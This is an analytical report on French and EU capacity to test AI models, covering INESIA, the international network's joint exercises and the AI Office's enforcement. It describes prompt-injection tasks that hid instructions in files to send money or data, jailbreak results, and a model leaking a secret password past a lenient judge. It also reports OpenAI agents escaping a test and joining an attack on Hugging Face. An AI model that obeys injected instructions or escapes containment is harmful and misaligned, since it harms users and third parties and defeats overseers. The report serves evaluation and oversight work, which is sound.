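SEPIA may well make AI products in France safer, but it isn't designed to find out whether a new model could help someone attack a hospital. The project on systemic risks comes closer. It aims to "objectify" these risks by setting independent evidence against the developers' own analyses. LeMagIT observed that OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own methods, and that independent researchers and the French testing company Giskard had examined some risks, such as the manipulation of information. For offensive hacking and for nuclear, radiological,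 biological and chemical weapons, it wrote, the public generally has to rely on the developers. This is largely true of France, although Britain's institute tests for some of these dangers.

INESIA's members plan to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways of reducing the risks, and assemble test datasets. This work is preparatory, and LeMagIT mentions no plan to test a named frontier model and publish the result. The members may also lack some of the expertise needed, because none of the four is a biology, chemistry or nuclear laboratory. The SGDSN, the prime minister's security secretariat, could presumably find specialists elsewhere in the state, but LeMagIT names no such partner, although it names several partners for SEPIA.

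The project on agents follows the same plan. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools, such as a browser or a command line. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, who is in charge of science at Inria, told a parliamentary hearing in April 2026 that agents could automate complex tasks but raised many questions about cybersecurity, loss of control and regulation. At the same hearing, recorded in Opecst's *Audition publique sur « Où va l'IA »* (2026), Patrick Pérez of the Paris research laboratory Kyutai said that models had become more autonomous within a year because they could now reason in stages and use outside tools.

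Agents are harder to test because small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes about 90%. A modest improvement in the underlying model can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, and a reassuring test of the previous model may be a poor guide to the new one. Testers also have to build an environment with accounts, files and websites, and make sure that the agent can't reach real ones. According to LeMagIT, representatives of the international network regard agents as a major challenge, even though the evaluation of language models has progressed. INESIA may share its work on agents with the other institutes, depending on the network's plans.

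In the third thematic group, on performance and reliability, the members will organise challenges open to French and foreign participants. The cross-cutting strand probably matters more. Its working group has to design, develop and install software and hardware for evaluations, and to maintain datasets, test scripts and rankings of models and agents. This suggests that INESIA still lacked common equipment for running tests a year after its launch.

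### Money, staff and computing power

No budget, staff number or computing allocation for INESIA has been found in any public document. LNE wrote in 2025 that the institute had the support of France 2030, the state's investment plan, but gave no amount. The Franco-German agreement of July 2026 came without details of projects or funding, according to *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA*, an article in the French business publication Alliancy. The article still referred to INESIA as a "future" institute, almost eighteen months after the institute was created.

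The most relevant sum is the €13.5 million for a research programme that Inria announced in September 2026, also under France 2030, to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a scientific information service, mentions neither INESIA nor the programme's duration. The amount is close to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's 2024 estimate for evaluation, which was €15 million over five years. If Inria also spread its money over five years, it would have €2.7 million a year, enough for about 27 posts at €100,000 each with nothing left for computing. Because this is research money, it will probably fund better methods before it funds a team that can test a new model within a week.

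The only published total for the security side is much larger and much less specific. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, put the SGDSN's payment credits for 2026 at €318 million, up €23 million, or almost 8%. This budget covers ANSSI and other services, and the increase has to fund cybersecurity, protection against foreign digital interference and support for the intelligence services. In a more detailed report, the Sénat called 2026 a pivotal year for ANSSI because the agency had new tasks, including a national cybersecurity strategy and preparations for two European directives. It also found that the 2025 allocation had been too small and needed topping up during the year.

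One of these directives, NIS2, could add substantially to ANSSI's work. The French bill to implement it would impose cybersecurity obligations on some 15,000 organisations in 18 sectors, up from six sectors today, and ANSSI would have to check thousands of companies, Clubic reported. In October 2026 the National Assembly took the bill off its agenda again, the day before the debate was due to start. The extra inspections have therefore not begun, but when they do, ANSSI and INESIA will need some of the same engineers.

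Institut Montaigne's early-2024 count of about fifteen AI evaluators at LNE is still the only staff figure for any member's testing team. The defence ministry planned 300 people for AMIAD when it announced that agency in March 2024, according to Journal du Net's *France 2030 : Sébastien Lecornu annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires*. AMIAD does far more than testing, but its size shows that France can staff an AI body when a single ministry owns it. In June 2026, Prime Minister Lecornu announced an extra €655 million of France 2030 money for AI, covering computing power, infrastructure, research and companies, and some of these categories could include evaluation.

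Computing power matters most when testers have a model's weights and want to run it themselves. At the April hearing, Pérez said that large general-purpose models have between a few billion and a few hundred billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 300 billion parameters takes up 600 gigabytes. Just loading it requires at least eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and hundreds of long test runs require many more if the testers want results quickly. Jean Ponce, a professor at the École normale supérieure, said at the same hearing that academic laboratories find it harder than companies to get the computing power that language models need.

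INESIA's members can probably get some computing time from public supercomputers. Inria and GENCI prepared the French bid for the EU's AI Factories. The bid is meant to give companies, researchers and public administrations a single place to apply for time on European supercomputers. This would suit research on open-weight models, which anyone can download. It would suit a developer's confidential weights or test questions that draw on classified knowledge poorly, because other users share the machines. A team that has an unreleased model for only one week also can't wait long for an allocation.

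### Sportisse's case for owning the tests

There is no known public agreement giving INESIA access to a developer's unreleased models. Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, told a press conference in November 2026 that he wanted "more intimate" relations between public evaluators and developers. Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* reported his argument that having their own test benches makes evaluators interesting for developers to talk to. He also said that Inria needed enough scientific and technical credibility for its evaluations to interest developers. Alliancy added that evaluation would remain unrealistic if developers refused to share information such as their models' weights.

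Sportisse was describing a trade. A developer has its own testers and can run any public benchmark overnight, so it has little to gain from an outside team that does the same. It may gain a lot from a team that has exercises in nobody's training data, or that knows of intrusions only a security agency has seen. INESIA could offer this if ANSSI and Inria really pooled what they know, so its federated structure looks like an advantage here.

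But good tests are unlikely to be enough. A model's weights are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and a good French test does not reduce the risk of a leak. The developer's own government may object too. The argument is also somewhat circular, because testers have to try out a test on very capable models to know whether it is any good. INESIA's members can partly avoid this problem by building and adjusting their tests on open-weight models, which they can do without asking anyone. But if the best closed models are more capable, they may easily solve exercises that no open model can.

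There is also some tension with the roadmap, because Sportisse spoke of proprietary test benches, while LeMagIT associated the datasets, scripts and tools of INESIA's shared infrastructure with open source. INESIA could publish the software that runs the tests and keep the exercises secret, as long as its members agree early which materials belong in each group.

When journalists asked Sportisse which criteria to judge a model by, he named none and referred them to the international AI safety report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He said the point was to be able to have criteria of one's own. His answer suggests that the tests he had in mind were still largely an ambition. He also said that few experts had foreseen how quickly systemic risks would grow, and that researchers now had to do very high-quality work in a hurry.

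The AI Act lets the AI Office demand the model weights that Sportisse hopes developers will share out of interest in the work. If Inria builds tests that developers take seriously, the Office would be an obvious user and could run them on models that no French body can obtain.

### The October defence council and the November expert report

Two events in autumn 2026 might have changed INESIA's mandate or means, but there is no public sign that either did. On 14 October, President Macron devoted a defence council to AI, which the Élysée placed on the same strategic level as space and nuclear technology. According to Clubic, the participants were to examine the risks to public administrations and companies and settle France's priorities at the national and European levels. The prime minister, the armed forces minister and the chief of the defence staff were due to attend.

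The SGDSN prepares these councils, so INESIA's findings can reach the president through few intermediaries. Clubic's report covers the agenda and expected participants but doesn't mention INESIA or any decisions, and no account of the outcome has been found. Defence councils are confidential, so ministers could have given INESIA new tasks or more money without announcing it.

The expert report came on 10 November. According to Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026), the state's advisory council on AI and digital affairs had set up a group of nine independent experts, led by Serena Villata, an AI researcher, and two psychiatrists, Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina. The group held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations on the risks to users from chatbots, AI companions and toys with built-in AI. France had 33 million users of generative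 AI at the start of the year.

An advisory report can't by itself change INESIA's mandate or budget, and we found no government decision changing either. But the report's subject would suit the institute fairly well. To test how a chatbot answers a distressed teenager over several weeks of conversation, testers need psychiatrists, a careful protocol and the same public interface the teenager uses, but not the model's weights or an agreement with the developer.

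## Joint tests by the international network, 2024 to 2026

Most of the public evidence on how French state engineers test general-purpose models comes from the international network's joint exercises, in which several institutes test the same models and compare their methods and results. France and the AI Office both belong to the network, which completed three exercises between October 2024 and July 2025. No new exercise from 2026 has been found, and members spent that year writing guidance on method instead.

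| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | What France did | What the AI Office or Commission did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, autumn 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain, Singapore | No specific role reported | No specific role reported |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore, with partial reruns by Australia and Japan | Graded the French answers | Took part, no specific role reported |
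| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large | Britain | Supplied a benchmark | Gave input and analysis |
| Agents, fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two unnamed models | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Supplied tasks, graded French, ran a variation | Took part, no specific role reported |
| Agents, cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two unnamed open models | Britain, the AI Office, Australia | No role reported | Ran tests |

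In all the joint tests, the network's members mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so the scores are more useful as evidence about testing than for judging the models.

### The first trial, autumn 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes began by testing Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the three only wanted to practise, so they chose public benchmarks that were probably too easy for the model.

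On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the American team measured 96.4% correct answers, the British team 94.8% and the Singaporean team 89.9%. The three teams then read each other's code and logs. The gap came from output parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's text, and from limits on how much the model could write while reasoning. If the program accepts only a bare number, for example, it can mark the correct answer "42 apples" as wrong. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2% without any change to the model.

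On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the teams' scores differed even though there was no error to fix. The American team wrote detailed instructions, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7. The Singaporean team gave it basic instructions with four worked examples and got 77.5, and the British team gave it basic instructions without examples and got 73.3. The British score is closer to what a casual user might see, while the American score better reflects what the model can do with some help, which is usually what matters for a dangerous ability.

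The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were all in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages and a French benchmark, February 2025

For the Paris summit in February 2025, Singapore and Japan led a test of whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Singapore gave Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 up to 699 prompts per language in ten languages, including English, French, Kiswahili and Telugu. Network members produced more than 6,000 new translations. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent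 crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Another model graded each answer as acceptable or unacceptable. People who knew the language then graded the answers too, and their grade counted where the two disagreed.

On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Vij and colleagues don't reveal which model was which. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, but both models protected privacy less well in English than in several other languages. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area in every language.

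The French graders found over 90% of answers to ordinary harmful requests acceptable. Results on jailbreaks depended almost entirely on the technique. Both models handled more than 90% of attempts that disguised a forbidden request, but only 20% of those that manipulated the format of the answer. An average of the two rates would be of very little use to a company assessing its own risk.

Some answers also passed by accident. In one French prompt, the model had instructions not to discuss space travel and received a simple coded message to decipher. The message asked for the name of the first crewed mission to land on the moon, but the model misread it as a question about the largest country in the world. Its answer counted as acceptable because it avoided the forbidden subject. A more capable model might have read the message correctly and failed.

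The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, led by Britain, for which France supplied a benchmark it had developed for internal use. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the British institute ran the French benchmark's 13,000 prompts ten times each on Mistral Large. It also ran the 40 tasks of Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, in English and Korean, ten times in each language.

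European Commission staff helped analyse the cybersecurity results. This may be the closest the Commission has publicly come to using a French test, although it isn't clear whether its staff worked on the French results or only on Cybench. The network's summary contains no success rates for either benchmark, so outsiders can't judge how well the French prompts distinguish a skilled model from a weak one.

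### AI agents, July 2025

The third exercise was the network's largest. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including English. One agent used a larger, closed-weight model (Model A), and the other used a smaller, open-weight model (Model B). Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) do not name either model in *International Joint Testing Exercise*.

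Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group were harmless requests with a trap, such as sending a message to a contact when several people in the address book had the same name. All the tools were simulated, so nobody could be harmed.

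Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. Model B passed 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. In French, Model A passed 51% and Model B passed 35%. A failure didn't always mean that the agent had done something dangerous, so these rates are less alarming than they look next to those of the February exercise. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong for technical reasons.

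A lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. Canada's institute, which graded the Farsi tests, found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. It suspected that the agents were simply worse at following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

The cybersecurity part used capture-the-flag exercises, which an agent solves by finding a hidden string. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the Office as one of the three members that ran these tests. The three members tested two openly released models (Models E and F) on the 40 Cybench exercises and 79 easier ones from the InterCode benchmark, with ten attempts at each exercise.

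In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the InterCode exercises and 10.5% of the Cybench exercises, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. Scores differed far more between benchmarks than between models. Two institutes could therefore have reached very different conclusions about Model E's hacking ability if one had run only InterCode and the other only Cybench.

### Why identical tests gave different results

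Translating the tests caused problems beyond word choice. For the agent tests, members had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated tools. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looked people up, the agent couldn't complete the task, and the failure could look like a weakness of the model. Differences in national law also caused problems. The February exercise included a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian grader pointed out that the copyright had already expired in Canada, so answering the prompt there wouldn't violate anyone's rights.

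The testers varied temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. When they raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on InterCode fell by about 39%, even though the agent tried a greater variety of approaches. Model F changed much less, probably because its other settings already limited the randomness. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing list of findings, but their detailed analysis indicates that Model E was the sensitive one.

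When the testers doubled Model E's text allowance on Cybench, it solved almost no additional exercises. It had used up the original allowance about 81% of the time on the exercises it failed, but it had mostly been repeating steps without making progress. Better models might benefit from the extra allowance.

The testers also removed either the tool for running Python programs or the tools for typing commands, while leaving both in the agents' instructions. Success rates fell only a little because the agents found workarounds, such as running system commands from inside a Python program. But without the Python tool, Model E used about 13 times as much text on InterCode, and Model F about 120 times as much. Two institutes that give an agent different tools might therefore report similar success rates if they have plenty of computing power, and quite different ones if they don't.

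Some exercises were faulty. The instructions for one named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed because of this. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. An automated scan flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest InterCode exercises but in very few of the easy ones, so some of the hardest may have been hard mainly because the agent couldn't download the files it needed. The testers thought that the affected exercises were still solvable, but that the faults may have lowered the scores.

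Automated grading added further error. In the February exercise, the judge model disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The joint figure for French is 8.3%, but the French graders reported about 3% disagreement on whether answers were acceptable, so the error rate seems to depend on how disagreements are counted. In the tests of agents, one judge model disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

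The judges were usually too lenient. They tended to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice. In one of the French tests, the model was supposed to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It replied that it couldn't reveal the password but could say it was not "Delta012". The judge concluded that the secret was safe. People also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

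France used its variation of the agent test to work on this problem. Under the standard instructions, the judge had to work out whether a task was malicious before grading the agent's behaviour, although the testers already knew the answer. The French team replaced that question with one about whether the agent's tools had failed, which makes it easier to tell an agent that behaves safely from one that just doesn't work. The team tried the new instructions in a complete run on a model it hosted itself. This was only a proof of concept, but it shows that French engineers could change a test's design as well as run it.

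### What pooling can gain

The agent results come from a single run of 156 tasks per language, so chance can produce sizeable differences. Model B passed 35% of the tasks in French and 24% in English, a difference of 11 points with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 21. Eight languages and two models give sixteen such comparisons with English, and roughly one of them would show a difference this clear by chance even if language had no effect.

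An invented example shows how institutes could do better together. Suppose that one institute attacks a model with 100 English prompts and 100 French ones, and that the attacks succeed 12 times in English and 20 times in French. The difference is 8 percentage points. If we treat the two sets of prompts as independent, its standard error is

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.052, or 5.2 points.

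The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives about −2 to 18 points. The institute can't rule out that the model is equally safe in both languages.

Now suppose four institutes each bring 100 different prompts per language and find the same rates overall, 48 successes out of 400 in English and 80 out of 400 in French. Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error, and the interval narrows to about 3 to 13 points. The institutes can say with some confidence that the safeguards are weaker in French. They couldn't have learned this by all running the same 100 prompts, because repeating prompts shows how much a model's answers to them vary but not how it handles new ones.

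The gain disappears if the tests aren't comparable. Suppose that two of the four institutes use a judge that misses half of the successful attacks in French. The combined count of French successes would fall from 80 to 60, and the interval would run from about −2 to 8 points. Because that interval includes zero, the institutes could no longer detect the real difference, and they couldn't discover the error from the calculation alone. The network's work on parsing and grading matters because adding more prompts reduces chance error but doesn't correct a biased judge.

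### Consensus and open questions, 2026

The members discussed these problems at technical workshops in San Diego in late 2025, held alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. In February 2026 they published a joint list of agreed practices and open questions. UK AISI described the list as not exhaustive, and the American announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, limits the consensus to automated evaluations. The list therefore set a common starting point for automated tests, which are the easiest kind to standardise.

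It left open how to test a whole AI system and not just the model inside it, how much evaluators should publish, and what they should do first when short of money and time. Individual members had offered answers by July, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA, which probably faces the problem of scarce resources as much as any other evaluator, took that question. It sensibly advised evaluators to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision, then to run cheap tests and go deeper only where those find something.

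The network published its first full guide to good practice in July 2026 under its new name, abbreviated NAAIMES. *Best Practice* (2026) addresses the disagreement over the 2024 reading test. It recommends that evaluators comparing models always score answers in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts to each model to measure its best performance. It also recommends checking automated judges against human grades on a representative sample, running several trials, and recording who hosted the model and whether its safeguards were on.

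One of the guide's rules is hard for small institutes to follow. Evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best out of a model should use one set of questions for tuning and another for the reported results. Otherwise, they may tune the prompts to the test. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. With 156 tasks, 31 to 47 would be left for the final result. At a pass rate of about 50%, the margin of error would be 14 to 18 points either way, compared with about 8 points for the full set. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions matters more. An institute with few questions of its own would therefore gain a lot from using its partners' questions.

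NAAIMES notes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible. The AI Office could use the network's practices in the guide to judge whether a developer's tests meet that standard. If a French or German institute followed the same practices, the Office could interpret its results without first working out how they were produced.

The guide leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, and assessments by subject experts. It also leaves out human uplift studies, which measure whether people with a model do better at a task than people with, for example, only a search engine. An institute would need several of these methods to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The members plan to work on agents next.

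### National capacity and unreleased models

The best evidence from these exercises on whether national bodies have something Brussels lacks is about language. French graders could tell when a model had misunderstood a prompt or when an automated judge had missed a leaked password. The AI Office will have to supervise models that people use in all 24 official EU languages, but the 2025 exercises on safeguards and agents covered only two of them, English and French. Institutes in other member states could fill much of this gap. The Commission has its own large translation service, but its translators would have to learn to grade answers for safety.

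In cybersecurity, the British institute ran a large benchmark that France had built. Five months later the AI Office ran tests on agents itself, and France had no reported part in them. This doesn't prove that France couldn't have run such tests, since the members may have divided the work in the most efficient way. But the agent tests show that by mid-2025 the AI Office had engineers who could run a demanding evaluation on open models, and that it didn't depend on the national institutes for all its technical work.

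None of the exercises shows whether either of them could find a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. Every model the network named was already available for download, as were the two in the agent hacking tests, and there is no sign that the unnamed closed model was unreleased. The members never had to negotiate access to a new model, test a version without safeguards in the week before its launch, or protect its weights. They also did not test whether models could help with biological or chemical weapons. Model E's score of 10.5% on Cybench is also a poor guide to the abilities of the best closed models, especially more than a year later.

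These tests may be the hardest to pool. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about what they publish, but should hold back sensitive datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. France can share French prompts about tax fraud with the whole network at little risk. But if ANSSI wrote a test based on intrusions that only it has seen, it would probably share the test with very few partners, which might not include the AI Office.

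## The EU AI Office's own testing capacity, 2024 to 2026

In the joint exercise of July 2025, the AI Office's engineers ran hacking tests on models that anyone could download. A year later the Office gained the power to examine closed models. At that point it had about 40 people in its safety unit, roughly €9 million for outside contractors, and plans for a secure test environment. By late November 2026 there was no public sign that it had opened a formal evaluation of any model.

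### Staff and recruitment

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. These are the best official figures. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Virkkunen was replying to a Polish member of the European Parliament, who asked after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules.

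Journalists' counts are slightly lower. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the safety unit at 36. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, from the Cypriot outlet Politis, gave a total of 71 for the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which would leave 35 for the second. The difference between 36 and "over 40" may only reflect whether, for example, trainees or officials on loan are counted as staff. Not all of these people test models. The safety unit's specialists also deal with companies, follow the technology and help to build legal cases.

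The Office has grown more slowly than the Commission intended. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, it recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and in 2025 it had more than 125 staff and wanted 35 more by the end of the year. If Virkkunen's figure counts staff the same way, the net gain by the following year was closer to 15. The Associated Press reported 38 additional staff at the end of July 2026, as relayed in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. It isn't clear whether these people had started work or the figure refers to posts the Commission was still advertising.

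Some early recruits were very good. Jan Brauner came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute. But in 2025 the safety unit had no head and the Office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser post had closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as the adviser about twenty months after that deadline. His duties include model testing and evaluation.

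The Commission's hiring rules probably account for part of the delay. In July 2026 it invited applications for about 40 contract posts in the two enforcement units, to be filled over 2027 if the budget allows. The conditions in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) would put off many experienced testers. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended up to a total of six years. Applicants must be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass a general EU recruitment test. The British institute is the obvious place to look for people who have already tested frontier models for a government, but most of its staff presumably can't apply.

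The call lists no salaries. Working conditions follow the EU's general rules for contract staff, so the Office has little room to match a developer's offer. The EU officially calls these recruits "Contract Staff for auxiliary tasks", though their work includes evaluating the systemic risks of the most capable models. Only one of the four advertised profiles is technical, and the others are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The Commission doesn't say how it will divide the 40 posts among the four profiles.

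### Contractors, computing power and secure facilities

The Office relies heavily on contractors for expertise in specific risks. In 2025 it announced a €9,080,000 tender in six lots. Five lots each cover one systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. A LessWrong post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, prices the cyber offence lot at €2 million, CBRN and loss of control at €1.8 million each, and manipulation at €1.2 million, which leaves €2.28 million for the other two lots. The contractors hold workshops with the Office to choose the scenarios and thresholds that matter, then build evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission", according to the tender notice in AuftragSelect's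 *Artificial Intelligence Act*. A consortium led by the American nonprofit FAR.AI won the CBRN lot and will also assess frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One member, SecureBio, already had a contract with the American government for biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). The whole tender is worth about two thirds of Inria's €13.5 million research programme on AI evaluation.

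There is no known public figure for the Office's computing power. It may not need much for some tests, because it can examine a model on the provider's own infrastructure. Its staff would then have to trust that the provider had switched off logging and that the model they tested was the one customers use. If the Office took a copy of the weights instead, it would need its own chips and a secure building.

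In September 2026 the Commission said it was working on secure test environments where it could examine the most advanced models itself, but gave no details, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the technology site Heise. An action plan from July had already promised a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments, as reported in cash.ch's *Nach US-Blockade*. Operators of energy networks, banks and hospitals are also supposed to learn from that platform. If the two projects are the same, the Commission will have to reconcile two different purposes, because a platform that helps many organisations find weaknesses is a risky place to keep a developer's model weights.

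A test environment also has to contain the model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reported similar incidents. Both companies have far more engineers than the AI Office, and the tests most useful to a regulator are those where the model tries to break into systems. The Commission would take a serious risk if political pressure led it to use an unfinished environment.

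### From obligations to enforcement

Providers of general-purpose models have had legal obligations since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models. These channels may prove more useful than several test benches, because the Office has too few testers to look everywhere, and an employee who knows that a developer ignored a worrying result can tell it where to look.

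The first formal requests for information followed three weeks later. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates them to 24 August. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law-firm article on Mondaq, gives 29 August, but that is too late because Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

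Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Office also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright and training data. The safety questions were about the developers' own precautions, so the Office could send them without having tested anything.

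It is not obvious how binding the August requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq notes that, for the AI systems the Office supervises, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but risks a fine if its answer is misleading. The rules on models are stricter. According to Euractiv, providers are legally obliged to reply, but the Commission has to send a second request before it can fine them for silence. On that reading, providers had to answer the August requests but could not be fined immediately for ignoring them. Companies did reply, and in November the Office was still analysing their answers.

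By then the Commission had become more interested in the escaped agents. At the end of July, its officials had said that OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents to Brussels before making them public. In November, however, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had received reports but had no overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Sometimes the companies didn't know what their agents were doing. On 6 November the Office therefore asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe.

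Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing phase, but would apply them once a model got out and affected the EU market. This is a reasonable way to deal with an attack that has already happened, but it gives the Office no right to test an unreleased model before an attack, when testing could prevent it.

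Punto Informatico described the requests as an investigation, but Virkkunen said in Lisbon that information requests always come first and that opening investigations was also possible. A formal evaluation of a model would be a further step, and there is no public evidence that the Office has taken it. The Office may have tried out closed models informally through customer interfaces, since that requires no legal decision.

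### The scientific panel's first months

The panel of 60 experts, appointed in June 2026, was supposed to give the Office some of the knowledge it lacked. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Kai Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, pointed out that at least 48 of the 60 seats had to go to experts from the EU and four associated countries. He doubted that the smallest states could all supply a specialist in advanced AI, and he wanted members who had personally uncovered dangerous abilities in models while working outside the big companies. Most of the members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, though academics can have that experience too. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a member, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel.

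Virkkunen called a special meeting on 9 October about loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves. Panel members then helped write the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which was the panel's first known contribution to enforcement. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. Specific questions are useful here because a developer can answer a vague one without revealing much.

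Testing is further off. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel met in person for the first time on 23 November and spent the afternoon discussing the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, CBRN risks and loss of control. This was nearly four months after enforcement began. The members also have other jobs, so one who can advise on how to design a biology test will rarely have six free weeks to run it.

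### What a national institute could add

The Office's best-documented need is for extra staff at busy times. Suppose that half of the 36 people in the safety unit run tests, in four teams, and that a team needs six weeks to test one model for one type of risk. These numbers are invented but not pessimistic. If three developers release new models in the same month and the Office wants to test each for four types of risk, it must run 12 tests. Four teams would need three rounds, or 18 weeks, and customers might have moved on to newer models before the last results arrived. If national institutes lent four more teams, the tests would take 12 weeks. The Office can't hire fast enough to handle a rush like this, since people who applied in September 2026 may start in 2027 at the earliest.

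The next clearest gap is expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Commission has paid an outside consortium for CBRN threat models and is looking for staff who know the field, so it evidently doesn't think it has enough knowledge in-house. A national AI institute may not have more. INESIA would probably have to bring in other parts of the French state, because its members lack laboratories in these fields.

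The gap in cybersecurity is smaller than one might expect, because many of the safety unit's technical staff come from this field and the Office has run hacking tests itself. ANSSI could tell testers which steps of an attack are difficult in practice, and a test that measures those steps would be more useful than another collection of puzzles. The Office already has staff who could use that advice and run the test themselves.

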